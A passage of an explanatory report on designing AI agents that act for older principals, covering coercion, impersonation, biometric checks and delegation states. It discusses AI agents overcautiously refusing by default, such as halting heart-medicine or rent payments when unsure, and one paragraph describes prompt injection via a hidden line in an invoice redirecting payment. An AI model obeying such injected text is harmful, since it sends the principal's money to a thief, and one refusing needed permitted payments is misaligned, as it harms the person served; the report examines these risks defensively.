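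Temporarily locking an account does not stop a coercer who can wait. Clark and Hengartner give the examples of an employer or an intrusive partner, who can try again when the lock expires or use it to shut the victim out of her own account. They propose a password of five dictionary words for such cases, with any other five dictionary words serving as a panic password. The victim can then give as many false passwords as the coercer demands, and many typing mistakes will produce a non-word, which the system rejects without raising an alarm. The scheme is elegant, but a frightened 78-year-old would have to invent five convincing words while being watched.

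An attacker can also bypass a user's passwords by forcing her to reset them. To prevent this, Clark and Hengartner propose that users create and reset important passwords in a controlled place, such as a bank branch.

### Coercion resistance

Election researchers study the same problem because people who vote online may not be alone. *TRIP* (2022) informally restates the definition by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson: a system resists coercion if the coercer cannot determine whether a voter obeyed, even if the voter is willing to obey. The last condition also prevents people from selling their votes, since they can't prove to the buyer that they voted as agreed.

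*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) defines coercion resistance more exactly. The voter must have a counter-strategy that almost always lets her vote as she wishes, and the coercer must be bad at detecting it. The system is δ-coercion-resistant if the probability that he concludes she obeyed never differs by more than δ (apart from a negligible amount) between when she did obey and when she secretly did not. If δ is 0, his conclusion is no better than a guess, and if it is 1, he may always be right.

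A refused payment is much harder to disguise than a discarded vote. Individual votes aren't published, but a son who demands $4,000 can check his own bank account. If payments arrive instantly, no secret signal, such as a panic password, can hide the fact that the money didn't come. If every payment to a new payee takes two days, he can't tell that his was refused until the two days are over. A secret signal is therefore most useful when combined with a delay that applies to everyone.

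Juels and colleagues' method gives voters fake credentials, whose votes the system silently discards. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people could use them. The study recruited 150 people in a suburban park in Boston for a mock election and gave 120 of them the option of fake credentials. Of those 120, 96% understood the idea and 53% said they would create a fake credential in a real election, but 10% voted with a fake one by mistake, even though they were calm and had just watched an instructional video. If an AI agent's users made mistakes as often with a panic code, one in ten would raise a false alarm the first time they tried to make a payment. The study did not test whether people would still know which credential was real months later.

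The secret also has to exist before the coercion begins. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for a large class of voting systems, nothing can defeat coercion at the last minute unless the voter and the authorities already share a secret. Roughly, a coercer who has the voter's device and knows everything the system expects her to know can do whatever she can. Loki, a 2024 voting system, uses the voter's history of freely cast votes instead of a prior secret. Qiao and colleagues found that this history can be predictable, especially early in an election, so a coercer can work through the possibilities.

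*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) calls taking a voter's keys and voting as her a simulation attack. In a forced abstention attack, the coercer stops her from voting. The equivalent of forced abstention for an AI agent would be a son who prevents his mother from revoking his access. A panic code may not help her, because he isn't asking her to enter anything.

### Limits that work without detection

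Attacks on cryptocurrency owners show the danger of letting one person move everything at once. In a "wrench attack", criminals use violence or threats to make someone transfer cryptocurrency. The transfer takes minutes and is difficult to recall. In March 2026, intruders in a home near Paris forced a couple to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), by the security company CertiK, counts 52 verified attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Home invasions rose from 1 to 20. France had 33 of the 52 attacks, although its interior minister gave a figure of 77, which included cases CertiK could not verify from public sources. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* recorded 72 attacks in 2025, 75% more than in 2024.

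It is less clear that the sums are rising. CertiK's total of $124.1 million for the first half of 2026 includes ransom demands, even ones that failed. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that criminals actually stole $30 million, according to *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026). *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (The Block, 2026) gives Chainalysis's total including attempts as $107 million, compared with about $180 million in 2025 and $316 million in 2024.

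CertiK recommends delays, spending caps and approval of large transfers by several people. It sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the advice is sound and would also suit a 78-year-old woman with ordinary savings of, say, $90,000. If transfers are instant, an intruder who stays for an hour can take all of it. If her bank and her AI agent release at most $1,000 immediately and delay the rest for 48 hours, he leaves with $1,000 and she can cancel the rest, even if neither the bank nor the agent detected the coercion.

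Qiao and colleagues note a known drawback of fake credentials, which is that the voter must deceive the coercer convincingly. A woman with a fixed delay on payments can truthfully say that she can't speed one up. If she can raise the limit on the spot, the coercer will make her raise it, so an increase should take at least as long as the delay. She should be able to lower the limit or cancel a payment immediately.

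| Control | Intruder who must leave within an hour | Son who lives with her | Cost when nobody is threatening her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 limit on immediate payments | Gets $1,000 | Can repeat the demand, unless there is also a monthly limit | A larger urgent payment has to wait |
| 48-hour delay above that limit | She can cancel after he leaves | Can watch her until the money moves | She may lose a roofer who wants a deposit today |
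| $5,000 monthly limit | Gets at most $5,000 | Needs 18 months to take $90,000 | She must plan large purchases |
| Second approver for large payments | Must reach two people | Succeeds if he is the approver or can frighten the approver | Someone else can refuse a competent adult |

A delay may also lead attackers to hold a victim for longer. Kidnappings in CertiK's count rose from 12 to 16, and one group in Malaysia held a man for four days until his family paid about $3 million. Attackers also threaten relatives, so a daughter who acts as second approver could become a target. For very large sums, a bank employee who does not know the family would be a safer second approver. CertiK does not compare victims who had these controls with victims who did not, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

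### When the coercer shares the device

Unlike a robber, an abusive partner or relative is still there the next day. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts and connected devices to monitor, threaten or control someone. The abuser may know the principal's passcode, share her tablet and read her conversations with the AI agent. He may also know her well enough to recognise a nervous answer. Merino and colleagues point out that letting voters replace a coerced vote later does not help if the coercer keeps the voter's device until the election closes. A 48-hour delay fails in the same way if the abuser keeps the principal's phone for two days.

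Records that protect a person from others can expose her to an abusive partner. Merino and colleagues give the example of a partner who demands the receipt that lets a voter check her own vote. Similarly, a full log of an AI agent's actions could show an abusive husband that his wife has paid a divorce lawyer. She needs to be able to keep some entries out of the shared view without leaving a visible gap.

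Asking the principal about coercion can also endanger her. If the AI agent asks on a shared screen, "Is anyone pressuring you to make this payment?", the abuser can answer no himself, or conclude that she has complained about him and punish her. A message that the agent has paused a payment because of "possible coercion" would be worse. It is safer to give a reason that is true for every user, such as that payments over $1,000 to a new person take two days. If the agent needs to ask her something more personal, it should use a time and place that she chose in advance, perhaps a call at work or a visit to her doctor's surgery.

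Language models can check a principal's messages for threats and should easily recognise an explicit one, such as "no pills until you sign", but most cases will be harder. A fair test of a model's ability would include ordinary family arguments, jokes between spouses and instructions that an abuser typed himself, and it would count false accusations as well as missed threats. It would also include cases in which a frightened principal types exactly what she would have typed if she were free, which no model could detect from the text alone.

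An abuser can also ask the AI agent whether his victim has set up a panic code. A truthful yes may put her in danger, but an agent that lies about panic codes will soon lose everyone's trust. The agent can avoid both problems by refusing to discuss security settings in conversation with any user, whether or not they have a code, so that its refusal doesn't reveal whether she has one.

She should also be free to have no hidden channel. If he finds one, he may become more violent, and she probably knows better than any software provider how he would react.

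## Telling the principal from an impersonator

A 78-year-old whose son coerces her into making a payment knows about it, but if someone impersonates her, she may not find out until she sees her bank balance. Technology handles impersonation better than coercion or lost capacity because a machine can test identity. But the tests make mistakes, including turning away the real principal.

### What the impostor has

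Some account thieves impersonate first the bank and then its customer. A thief phones the 78-year-old, says he works in her bank's fraud department, and persuades her to read out the one-time code just sent to her phone. He then logs in to the bank as her and resets the password, which locks her out. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover between January and late November 2025, with losses of over $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint, although the victims include businesses. An AI agent's account could be worth more to a thief than a bank login, because it may give access to her savings, email and shopping.

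A thief can impersonate the principal without logging in. When the principal logs in to a website, it gives her browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps her logged in. If malicious software copies the token, the thief's browser can pass for hers. Without any such software, someone who picks up her unlocked phone can use the accounts she is logged in to.

Recognising the principal's voice is no longer a reliable test of identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of the same speaker, the median listener said yes 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. NIST's digital identity guidelines of July 2025 forbid services from authenticating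 people by voice, so an AI agent on a smart speaker would need another way to confirm a payment.

An impostor may be able to act as the principal without logging in or facing an identity check. South points out that AI agents take instructions from documents, images and emails as well as typed commands. For example, a roofer's invoice could contain a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explain that this kind of prompt injection bypasses the governance layer, which checks instructions against policy, without breaching the authentication layer. This happens because the model interprets the text before the policy check.

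To guard against impersonators, an AI agent should accept instructions only from the principal's own authenticated channel and treat everything else it reads as information. Software outside the language model has to enforce this rule, because an impersonator writes text to fool the model. The rule is harder to apply when the principal forwards an invoice and writes "deal with this". The request is the principal's, but a stranger may have written the account number, so the agent should compare it with earlier invoices and show the principal any change.

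| What the impostor has | What he usually lacks | A check that exploits this |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen session | Her phone and fingerprint | A new passkey check before each important action |
| Her unlocked phone | Her face or finger, and perhaps her PIN | A fingerprint or face check at the moment of payment |
| A clone of her voice or face | Her phone | A passkey, or a call to a number already on file |
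| An account he has reset | Her old phone number and devices | Confirmation through the contact details from before the reset |
| Text that the AI agent will read | Any credential of hers | A rule that documents cannot give instructions |

### Passkeys

A passkey is a signing key, usually stored on her phone or computer, that works only with the website or service she created it for. A fake bank page has the wrong address, so it can't get a signature that the real bank would accept. One-time codes lack this protection because a thief can type her code into the real site. NIST also restricts codes sent over the phone network, so a service that uses them must explain the risks and offer an alternative. A passkey would stop the caller from the "fraud department", unless the bank let him reset her account by a weaker method.

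Before the phone uses the passkey, it checks her face, fingerprint or PIN. NIST's guidelines require this check to be separate from unlocking the phone, so a thief who snatches an unlocked phone still has to pass it. But the same PIN may serve for both, so a relative who knows it will pass the check. Designers can't require a fingerprint, because the guidelines always require an alternative to biometrics.

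### How small error rates add up

A biometric check scores how closely a new sample matches the stored one and accepts the sample if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances, where the check accepts someone else, but increases false rejections, where it rejects the principal.

NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000, and recommends that fewer than 5% of genuine attempts fail. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allow certified products to falsely reject up to 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the level of certification. They also allow up to 7% or 15% of fakes of any one kind, such as printed photos, to succeed. Products probably do better than these limits, since vendors leave a margin to be sure of passing.

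The one-in-10,000 figure assumes an impostor who makes no effort to resemble the principal, and it also depends on who the impostor is. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test in which the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for pairs of demographically similar people than for random pairs. An increase of that size would turn one in 10,000 into about one in 900. A sister might look more like the principal than a demographically similar stranger does.

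A failed fingerprint check is, on its own, very weak evidence of an impostor. Suppose the 78-year-old approves three actions a day with her fingerprint, and the scanner falsely rejects her 5% of the time. That is about 55 false rejections in 1,095 checks a year, or roughly one a week. Even a 1% rate would produce about 11. If a thief also tries twice that year and fails both times, 55 of the 57 rejections at the 5% rate will have been hers.

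### Liveness tests

A liveness test checks whether the camera is pointing at a live person instead of a photo, a mask or a screen. Active tests require the person to do something, such as turn her head, while passive tests only analyse the images. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems accepted enough real people to meet its standard, but only one caught enough fakes.

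That one, from the company Paravision, wrongly rejected under 0.5% of real people and accepted 1.7% of fakes. An active system from Idemia Public Security also met every threshold, with rates of 4.8% and 3.3%, but it took 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 for Paravision's. Another active system caught every fake but rejected about 6% of real people. In an earlier test, one system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, although the median was 2%, as Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports. Because systems vary this much, a bank can tell very little about the reliability of an AI agent provider's checks if it knows only that the provider "uses liveness detection".

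Criminals can also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake video into the software. NIST therefore advises services to check that the images come from a trustworthy sensor.

### Watching throughout the session

Continuous authentication keeps checking the user's identity after login, using their face, typing, walk or way of holding the phone. It is meant to catch someone who takes over an unlocked device.

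In *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026) tested a system that analyses an image from the front camera every second. It keeps a trust score that starts at 1, and the device locks when the score falls below 0.5. While a face is in view, the score moves towards a measure of how well that face matches the owner's. When no face is in view, the system multiplies the score by e^(−t/60) after t seconds, so a full score drops below 0.5 in about 42 seconds. An owner who puts her phone down to look for her glasses could easily take longer than that and find it locked.

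In the controlled phone recordings, the system never locked out the owner. In everyday use, it locked out the owner in 27 of 121 five-minute recordings, or 22.3%. In 21 of the 27, the face was partly hidden or out of view, for example because the person was eating. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced the rate to 8.3% but raised the average time to lock out an intruder from 9 to 20 seconds. Someone who uses her phone for five minutes a day would be falsely locked out on about 81 days a year at the higher rate and 30 at the lower. The system stopped every intruder, but none of them tried to evade it. The volunteers were aged 20 to 64, so the results may not hold for a 78-year-old.

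Monitoring a person's typing is less intrusive than monitoring their face, but typing is also less distinctive. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports equal error rates (the rates at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 3.77% when people typed a set text and 10.05% when they typed freely, as they would to an AI agent. The paper multiplies the two to estimate that an impostor has a 0.38% chance of passing both tests. This assumes the errors are independent, in which case the genuine user would fail at least one test about 13% of the time.

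A bank can't do this monitoring when an AI agent operates its website, because the typing it measures is no longer the principal's. The check would have to run where she talks to the agent, so the agent's provider would have another record of her behaviour to protect.

### When the principal has changed

Some users are falsely rejected more often than others. If 19 users in 20 have a false-rejection rate of 3% and the twentieth has a rate of 43%, the average is 5%. At three checks a day, most users would face about 33 false rejections a year and the twentieth about 471.

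A genuine user whom a biometric check rejects is likely to be someone whose body has changed. Fingerprint ridges wear down with age. A stroke can slur speech and make one side of the face droop, Parkinson's disease alters typing and walking, and a hip replacement changes a person's gait. The check may therefore be most likely to mistake a woman for an impostor when she has just come home from hospital and most needs her AI agent to work.

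There is little good evidence on the size of these effects, and NIST's rule on demographic groups doesn't help much. It requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every group, which limits how easily someone can impersonate a member of any group, but it sets no limit on false rejections for each group. It names sex and skin tone as categories, but not age or disability.

NIST allows systems to update the stored sample as a person changes. This can keep up with slow ageing but not with a sudden change such as a stroke. A system that learns from whoever uses the phone may also gradually learn to accept somebody else.

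### Confirming through another channel

If the checks are inconclusive, the AI agent can contact the principal by a route she set up in advance. The FBI advises anyone who gets a suspicious call from someone claiming to be from their bank to hang up, find the correct number and call it. An AI agent can do the same by calling the number the principal registered and ignoring any number in the suspect message. This check relies on the registered number rather than on recognizing the voice that answers.

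A call to a stolen phone reaches the thief, so identity checks should go through a different device, such as a landline, or a person who knows the principal, such as a bank employee. Security questions are a poor substitute because the answers, such as the name of her first pet, may be on social media.

The route for contacting the principal is only as secure as the procedure for changing it. If a thief who resets the password can replace the phone number a minute later, the AI agent will call the thief. A change of number should take several days and trigger a message to the old number. This delay hinders a principal who has lost her phone, so she should register two routes from the start.

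### The helper who looks like a thief

Suppose a granddaughter logs in to her 78-year-old grandparent's bank account to pay the water bill. The bank receives the correct password from an unfamiliar device, with typing that doesn't match the account holder's, just as it would if a thief had logged in.

This kind of help is common. Foong (2025), in *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, surveyed 657 adults and found that 49% had helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. Of the 261 who had helped with finances, 89 had no formal access, such as a joint account or their own login. More than half of the informal helpers knew the owner's username and password.

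The most common reasons were that the owner didn't know the technology or found the task difficult, while physical and cognitive limitations were less common. A shared password is therefore poor evidence that its owner has lost capacity. These reasons also mean that an AI agent the owner can talk to might remove some of the need for helpers.

In *Password sharing is common for older adults*, Latulipe and Havens (2024) blame banks for not giving carers a better way to help. According to the version of their article in The Fitzhugh, a Canadian newspaper, a joint account is a bad substitute because it treats the carer as an owner of the money, and the older adult may have no recourse if the carer misuses it.

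It is better to give the helper a named login. The granddaughter could have her own passkey, which would let her see the bills and pay existing payees up to $300 a week. She couldn't add payees, read messages or change security settings, and her access would end after six months unless her grandmother renewed it. The log would show who paid what. Unfamiliar typing on the grandmother's own login would also be more suspicious, since honest helpers would no longer need to use it.

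The granddaughter may need a substitute while she is away. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who are forbidden to pass on any of their authority share their credentials instead. It would be safer to let her lend her brother the bill-paying permission for two weeks, with limits no higher than her own.

Named access has to be almost as easy as telling someone a password, or people will keep sharing passwords. It should also be set up before an emergency, because *Account Password Sharing in Ordinary Situations and Emergencies*, a survey of 208 people, found that older adults were more likely than young adults to share passwords in one. A helper with named access can still steal. At $300 a week, the granddaughter could take $15,600 a year if one of the existing payees were her own account. Foong argues that formal access also needs monitoring, but did not test whether it reduces theft.

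### What perfect identification would leave unsolved

Even a perfect identity check could show only that the 78-year-old herself approved a $4,000 payment, not whether her son had threatened her or whether she understood what she was approving. The FIDO Alliance's requirements note that liveness detection "cannot infer" a person's intent, so a frightened woman could still pass it. Better identification could also encourage coercion, because a thief who can't copy her face has a reason to make her look at the phone.

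## Checking the principal's state before each action

When the AI agent orders heating oil in July, the 78-year-old's approval is six months old. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the standard example, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file. If an attacker swaps in a different file between the two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Each step works as designed, but the programmer wrongly assumed that nothing would change between them.

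Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to delegation, arguing that a system should judge authority when an AI agent acts, because authority that was valid when granted may have lapsed since. Human helpers often catch such lapses without thinking about it. A neighbour who bought the oil would hear about the principal's stroke and ask the family what to do, whereas an AI agent keeps ordering until something stops it.

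Programmers can often fix the fault by combining the check and the use into one step, or by locking the file until both are finished. A person's health and wishes can't be locked, so checking on the principal just before a payment shortens the time in which they could change but doesn't eliminate it. A payment can even go out while a revocation is in transit. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* recommends deciding in advance whether an action already under way may finish and how to record it.

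A delay between checking the principal's state and acting leaves more time for that state to change. If the AI agent checks at noon on Monday and the bank releases the money at noon on Wednesday, the principal could fall ill or change her mind in those two days. The AI agent should therefore check once when it schedules the payment and again just before the release.

### Five states

Bucci and colleagues' threat model is the most direct proposal for such a check, but it is at an early stage. It is an editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on digital identity standards, and it lists no ratified version. The draft is undated, though it mentions a demonstration in April 2026, and its "latest draft" link leads to a companion report. The foundation's *Trusted AI Agents Working Group* page lists the threat model as an active project, and a task force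 on delegated authority meets weekly.

The draft's central idea is the principal's "subject agency state", Bucci and colleagues' term for how far she can currently authorize, redirect, confirm or revoke what an AI agent does for her. They distinguish five states.

| State | What suggests it | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | She is present, coherent and reachable | Follow her instructions and accept new ones |
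| Temporarily unavailable | An expected, limited absence, such as sleep or a flight | Continue what she has already approved, without alerting anyone |
| Impaired | She is present but less responsive, or behaves unlike herself | Do only what she allowed in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | A sustained silence, with an unknown or medical cause | Follow her recorded wishes under a person she named, who takes over |
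| Permanently incapacitated | A formal assessment by a designated evaluator | Follow her recorded wishes under a durable power of attorney or similar instrument |

The scheme has three requirements. First, the principal must record her wishes in advance for each state, and instructions she gives while impaired cannot override them. She might write that if she becomes confused, the AI agent should keep paying the utilities and her cleaner but sell nothing. Second, the system must work out her state at run time from evidence such as whether she responds and how her behaviour compares with her usual pattern. Third, each state must correspond to a set of powers, and the system must record every change of state and its cause.

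The states apply to every person in a chain of delegation. If a granddaughter gives her brother permission to pay the bills and then falls seriously ill, the system should reconsider his access as well. People can also gain the ability to decide, as in Bucci and colleagues' example of a parent whose AI agent helps with a child's care until the child is old enough to take over the authority.

### Two payments

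Bucci and colleagues want four things established at the moment of action: that the agent's authority is current, that the chain of delegation is valid, that the action still serves the principal's purpose, and what state the principal is in. A designer could turn these requirements into a short procedure.

1. The AI agent checks that the grant is valid, including its signatures, its expiry date and whether she has withdrawn it. If the grant fails, the AI agent stops.
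2. It checks that the action is within scope. If it has already moved $1,500 from her savings this month, another $4,000 would exceed her $5,000 limit, and it has to ask her.
3. It checks that she still wants the task done, by comparing her request with what has happened since. If the answer is unclear, it asks.
4. It checks her state, using only the evidence she has agreed to let it use and anything people have reported to the provider.
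5. It acts, restricts itself to what she allowed for that state, asks her or someone she named, or stops. It records which it did and why.

Ordinary software can carry out the first two steps reliably. The third usually needs a language model, which hostile text can fool, so its output should only make the AI agent more cautious. For example, a message saying that the principal "definitely still wants" a payment should never raise a limit.

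The third step catches what Bucci and colleagues call ghost execution, in which valid credentials keep authorizing actions after their purpose has ended. If she sells her house in May, the oil mandate still passes the first two steps in July. Refreshing a token doesn't help, because renewal doesn't check whether the task is still worth doing.

Here is how the $4,000 transfer fares in each of the four stories, assuming that she has moved nothing else this month.

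| Story | Grant and scope | Task still wanted | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is paying a roofer | Pass | Yes, and the quote is in her email | Normal | Act |
| Her son has threatened her | Pass | She confirms it | Normal | Act |
| A thief has her phone and PIN | Pass | The thief confirms it | Normal, or impaired if his typing looks unlike hers | Act, or hold the instruction |
| She has dementia and doesn't understand | Pass | She confirms it | Impaired, if the system notices | Hold the instruction, or act if it doesn't notice |

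Checking the principal's state before each action directly addresses only her dementia. It may stop the thief who impersonates her, but only if the agent mistakes him for her in a confused state. It does not protect her from coercion by the son.

The procedure works better for a routine bill. Suppose an AI agent is authorised to pay its principal's electricity bill every month, up to $200, and a $140 bill arrives while she is in hospital. The grant is valid, the amount is within scope, and her house still needs electricity. If she is temporarily unavailable, the agent pays. If she is impaired, it pays only if she listed paying utilities among the things it may do in that state. If she is unresponsive, her earlier wishes still count, but the person she named is now in charge. Bucci and colleagues provide no procedure for a principal who has named nobody, although she may need one most.

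### Standards that could carry the signal

If an AI agent's provider learns that a customer has had a stroke, her bank also needs to know before it can treat her payments differently. The Shared Signals Framework lets one company send another a signed notice of a security event. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines notices of events that affect access already under way, such as the revocation of a login session. If her daughter reported the stroke, the provider could warn the bank through the same channel within seconds. Bucci and colleagues think these two standards are the most likely to carry such warnings, but neither defines a message about the principal's state or establishes who may issue one.

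Token revocation cancels an entire credential. This suits a stolen phone but not a gradual loss of capacity, where no single event prompts anyone to revoke. Revocation also can't stop an AI agent from selling shares while letting it keep paying for electricity.

Under attenuated delegation, anyone who passes on authority can pass on no more than they hold. Two credential formats, ZCAP and UCAN, enforce this. An AI agent allowed to spend $5,000 could authorize a travel-booking AI agent to spend $300, and that agent could not raise its limit to $400. Neither format records whether the person who first granted the authority is still able to consent to its use.

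Designers could still get some of the benefit now by using narrow grants. The 78-year-old could sign one lasting grant for utilities and prescriptions, and a wider one that lapses unless she renews it each month. If she became too ill to renew it, the wider grant would expire and the essential payments would continue, without anyone having to classify her state. However, her son could still force her to renew the wider grant.

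Other proposals deal with the purpose of a task. Bucci and colleagues credit Dick Hardt's AAuth protocol with treating the "mission" as an object separate from the credential. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals called AAuth. Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. Flanagan's examples of evidence for an authorization decision include the AI agent's previous actions and its progress towards an objective, but not the principal's condition, which would also fit.

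A check made when an agent uses its authority may still cover only facts established earlier. Proof's *Delegate Authority* documentation describes a product, still in early access, that runs when an AI agent presents its credential. The product confirms that a verified person authorized the delegation and that the agent is the one named. Both could be true even if that person has since fallen into a coma.

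Engineers have had good reason not to simply add a field for the principal's state. A company can observe directly that a login session has ended, but "impaired" is a judgement about a person that may take away her control of her money. It is also sensitive, because if her bank, pharmacy and grocer all received it, a dishonest employee at any of them would have a list of easy targets. A message asking the bank to confirm a payment with her by another route would reveal much less and often be enough.

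### Where NIST's work stands

NIST is the most obvious body to coordinate such a signal in the United States, but its project on AI agent identity is still in planning. The project began in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle authority that someone exercises "on behalf of" another, how to tie an AI agent's identity to a human's, and whether permissions could change when the agent's circumstances change, for example when it gains new tools. They don't ask whether permissions could change when the principal's circumstances do.

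The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk on the planned demonstration project. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for call centres, responded that systems should verify that the human who delegates is genuine. Such checks would help against impersonation, but Pindrop also has a commercial interest in them. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page (the "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") offers a summary of the comments, still invites more, and lists a draft project description as a later step.

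In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described consumers' AI agents as the harder case, because a business has little control over them. Like South, the post warns of reflexive approval, which attackers already exploit by flooding a phone with login prompts until the owner accepts one. An agent therefore can't check its principal's state just by asking her before every payment.

NIST has made more progress on credentials. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. Some respondents to a separate NIST inquiry into AI agent security called for revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Faster revocation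 would limit the damage from a stolen token, but someone still has to know there is a reason to revoke it. Bucci and colleagues list the principal's current ability to authorize or revoke among the matters NIST has not addressed.

### Who decides what state she is in

Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must have the authority to determine the principal's state, but they do not say who. They require a qualified assessment only for permanent incapacity, so software alone could label her impaired or unresponsive, even though either label takes control away from her. They report that working systems have derived the state from people's behaviour in real time, but they give no error rates. Without those, their report does not show that the labels are right, and at plausible error rates most alarms about lost capacity would be false.

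None of the candidates is ideal. The provider and her relatives may gain from a particular finding about her capacity, a bank sees only her finances, and a doctor can't be expected to assess her at 7 p.m. whenever a payment is due. Software could reasonably establish plain facts, such as that she has missed three calls since Tuesday, while a human assessor draws any conclusion about her capacity. She could then challenge the facts and the conclusion separately.

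In their draft, Bucci and colleagues also call for more monitoring than their argument supports. They want the principal's state evaluated continuously, but a fault that arises between approval and action requires a check only when the AI agent is about to act. If the agent pays bills on two days a week, it doesn't need to check her state on the other five.

Coercion is not one of the five states, though it arguably fits the definition. A woman whose son is standing over her can't freely revoke anything, so her ability to direct the AI agent is already reduced. But she is still present, coherent and reachable, which are the signs of a normal state. Bucci and colleagues treat impersonation as a failure of authentication, which leaves the state check vulnerable to it. A thief who answers the AI agent's messages will make a principal seem responsive even if she is unconscious in hospital.

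A sixth state called "coerced" could endanger her if her son discovered it. The agent should check her identity and whether she is under pressure separately from her state, and a "normal" state should not exempt a large transfer from either check.

### When silence hands over control

In the draft, authority passes to the person she named once her state becomes unresponsive, without "a human decision in the moment". This avoids a delay when she is seriously ill and nobody is available to approve anything. It also gives that person a reason to make her unreachable. If she named her son, he could hide her phone for ten days and take control under her own rule.

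An innocent absence could have the same result. If the principal tells the AI agent about a planned hip operation, her absence counts as temporary unavailability, but an absence caused by a fall on the stairs does not. Bucci and colleagues don't specify how long a silence must last to separate the two states. Any single limit would suit some people badly, since a woman whose bills are paid automatically may have no reason to contact her AI agent for a month.

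When the principal stops responding, the agent has good reason to suspend unusual spending, keep essential payments going and ask someone to knock on her door. It should not give anyone new powers just because she is silent. A handover to a human decision-maker should depend on evidence from someone who has seen her or knows where she is.

### New instructions from an "impaired" person

The rule for the impaired state conflicts with the presumption of capacity in English law. Under the draft, a departure from a principal's usual pattern is enough for the AI agent to stop treating her new instructions as authoritative. Bucci and colleagues recognize that capacity varies with the subject and the circumstances, but they assign the principal only one state at a time, so a woman who can't follow a bond sale would also lose the power to change her grocery order.

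She might also lose the power to object. Cancelling a payment or dismissing the AI agent is a new instruction, so on a strict reading the system would hold that instruction until it decided she had recovered. Instructions to stop spending should take effect whatever her state, except that they should not stop essential payments she chose to protect while she was well.

The draft's rule could protect a woman with dementia who orders $900 of gift cards for a stranger every evening. An AI agent that obeyed her until a doctor assessed her could empty her savings. This risk justifies questioning the gift cards, but not refusing everything she asks for. A general refusal is easier to defend if the principal chose both the refusal and what triggers it, as someone with bipolar disorder might before an episode of mania.

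Recorded wishes also go out of date. Suppose a principal writes at 78 that nobody should ever sell her house. At 81 she is mildly confused but clearly wants to move nearer to her daughter. Under the draft, an AI agent that has labelled her impaired would follow the older instruction. It would then be relying on a three-year-old check, which is the problem the draft was meant to fix.

### Stopping and continuing

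If a system can't confirm that an action is authorized, Bucci and colleagues want it to refuse by default. They allow exceptions for emergencies and for cases where refusing would be worse than continuing, if designers explicitly justify them. Bucci and Lu apply the default even during network outages, but they add that refusing also has consequences and should follow rules set in advance.

Refusing by default is much less safe when the principal depends on the action than when a stranger asks to enter an office. If an AI agent stops ordering a principal's heart medicine because it can't determine her state, it protects her authority over the prescription but harms her. If a service that reported principals' states failed on the first of the month, every AI agent that relied on it could miss its principal's rent payment that day.

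The better default depends on how likely and how harmful each possible mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would no longer want a payment, *L* the loss if the AI agent makes it anyway, and *H* the harm if the agent withholds a payment she does want. Continuing to pay has the lower expected loss when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* < *H*/(*L* + *H*).

For the $140 electricity bill, suppose a disconnection would cost her $300 in fees and spoiled food. The threshold is 300/440, or 68%, so the AI agent should pay unless it is fairly sure she wouldn't want it to. For the $4,000 transfer, suppose waiting would cost her $200 because she has to find another roofer. The threshold is 200/4,200, or just under 5%, so even a small doubt justifies asking first. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of the harm from a cold house in January, but any plausible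 figures would give the two payments different defaults.

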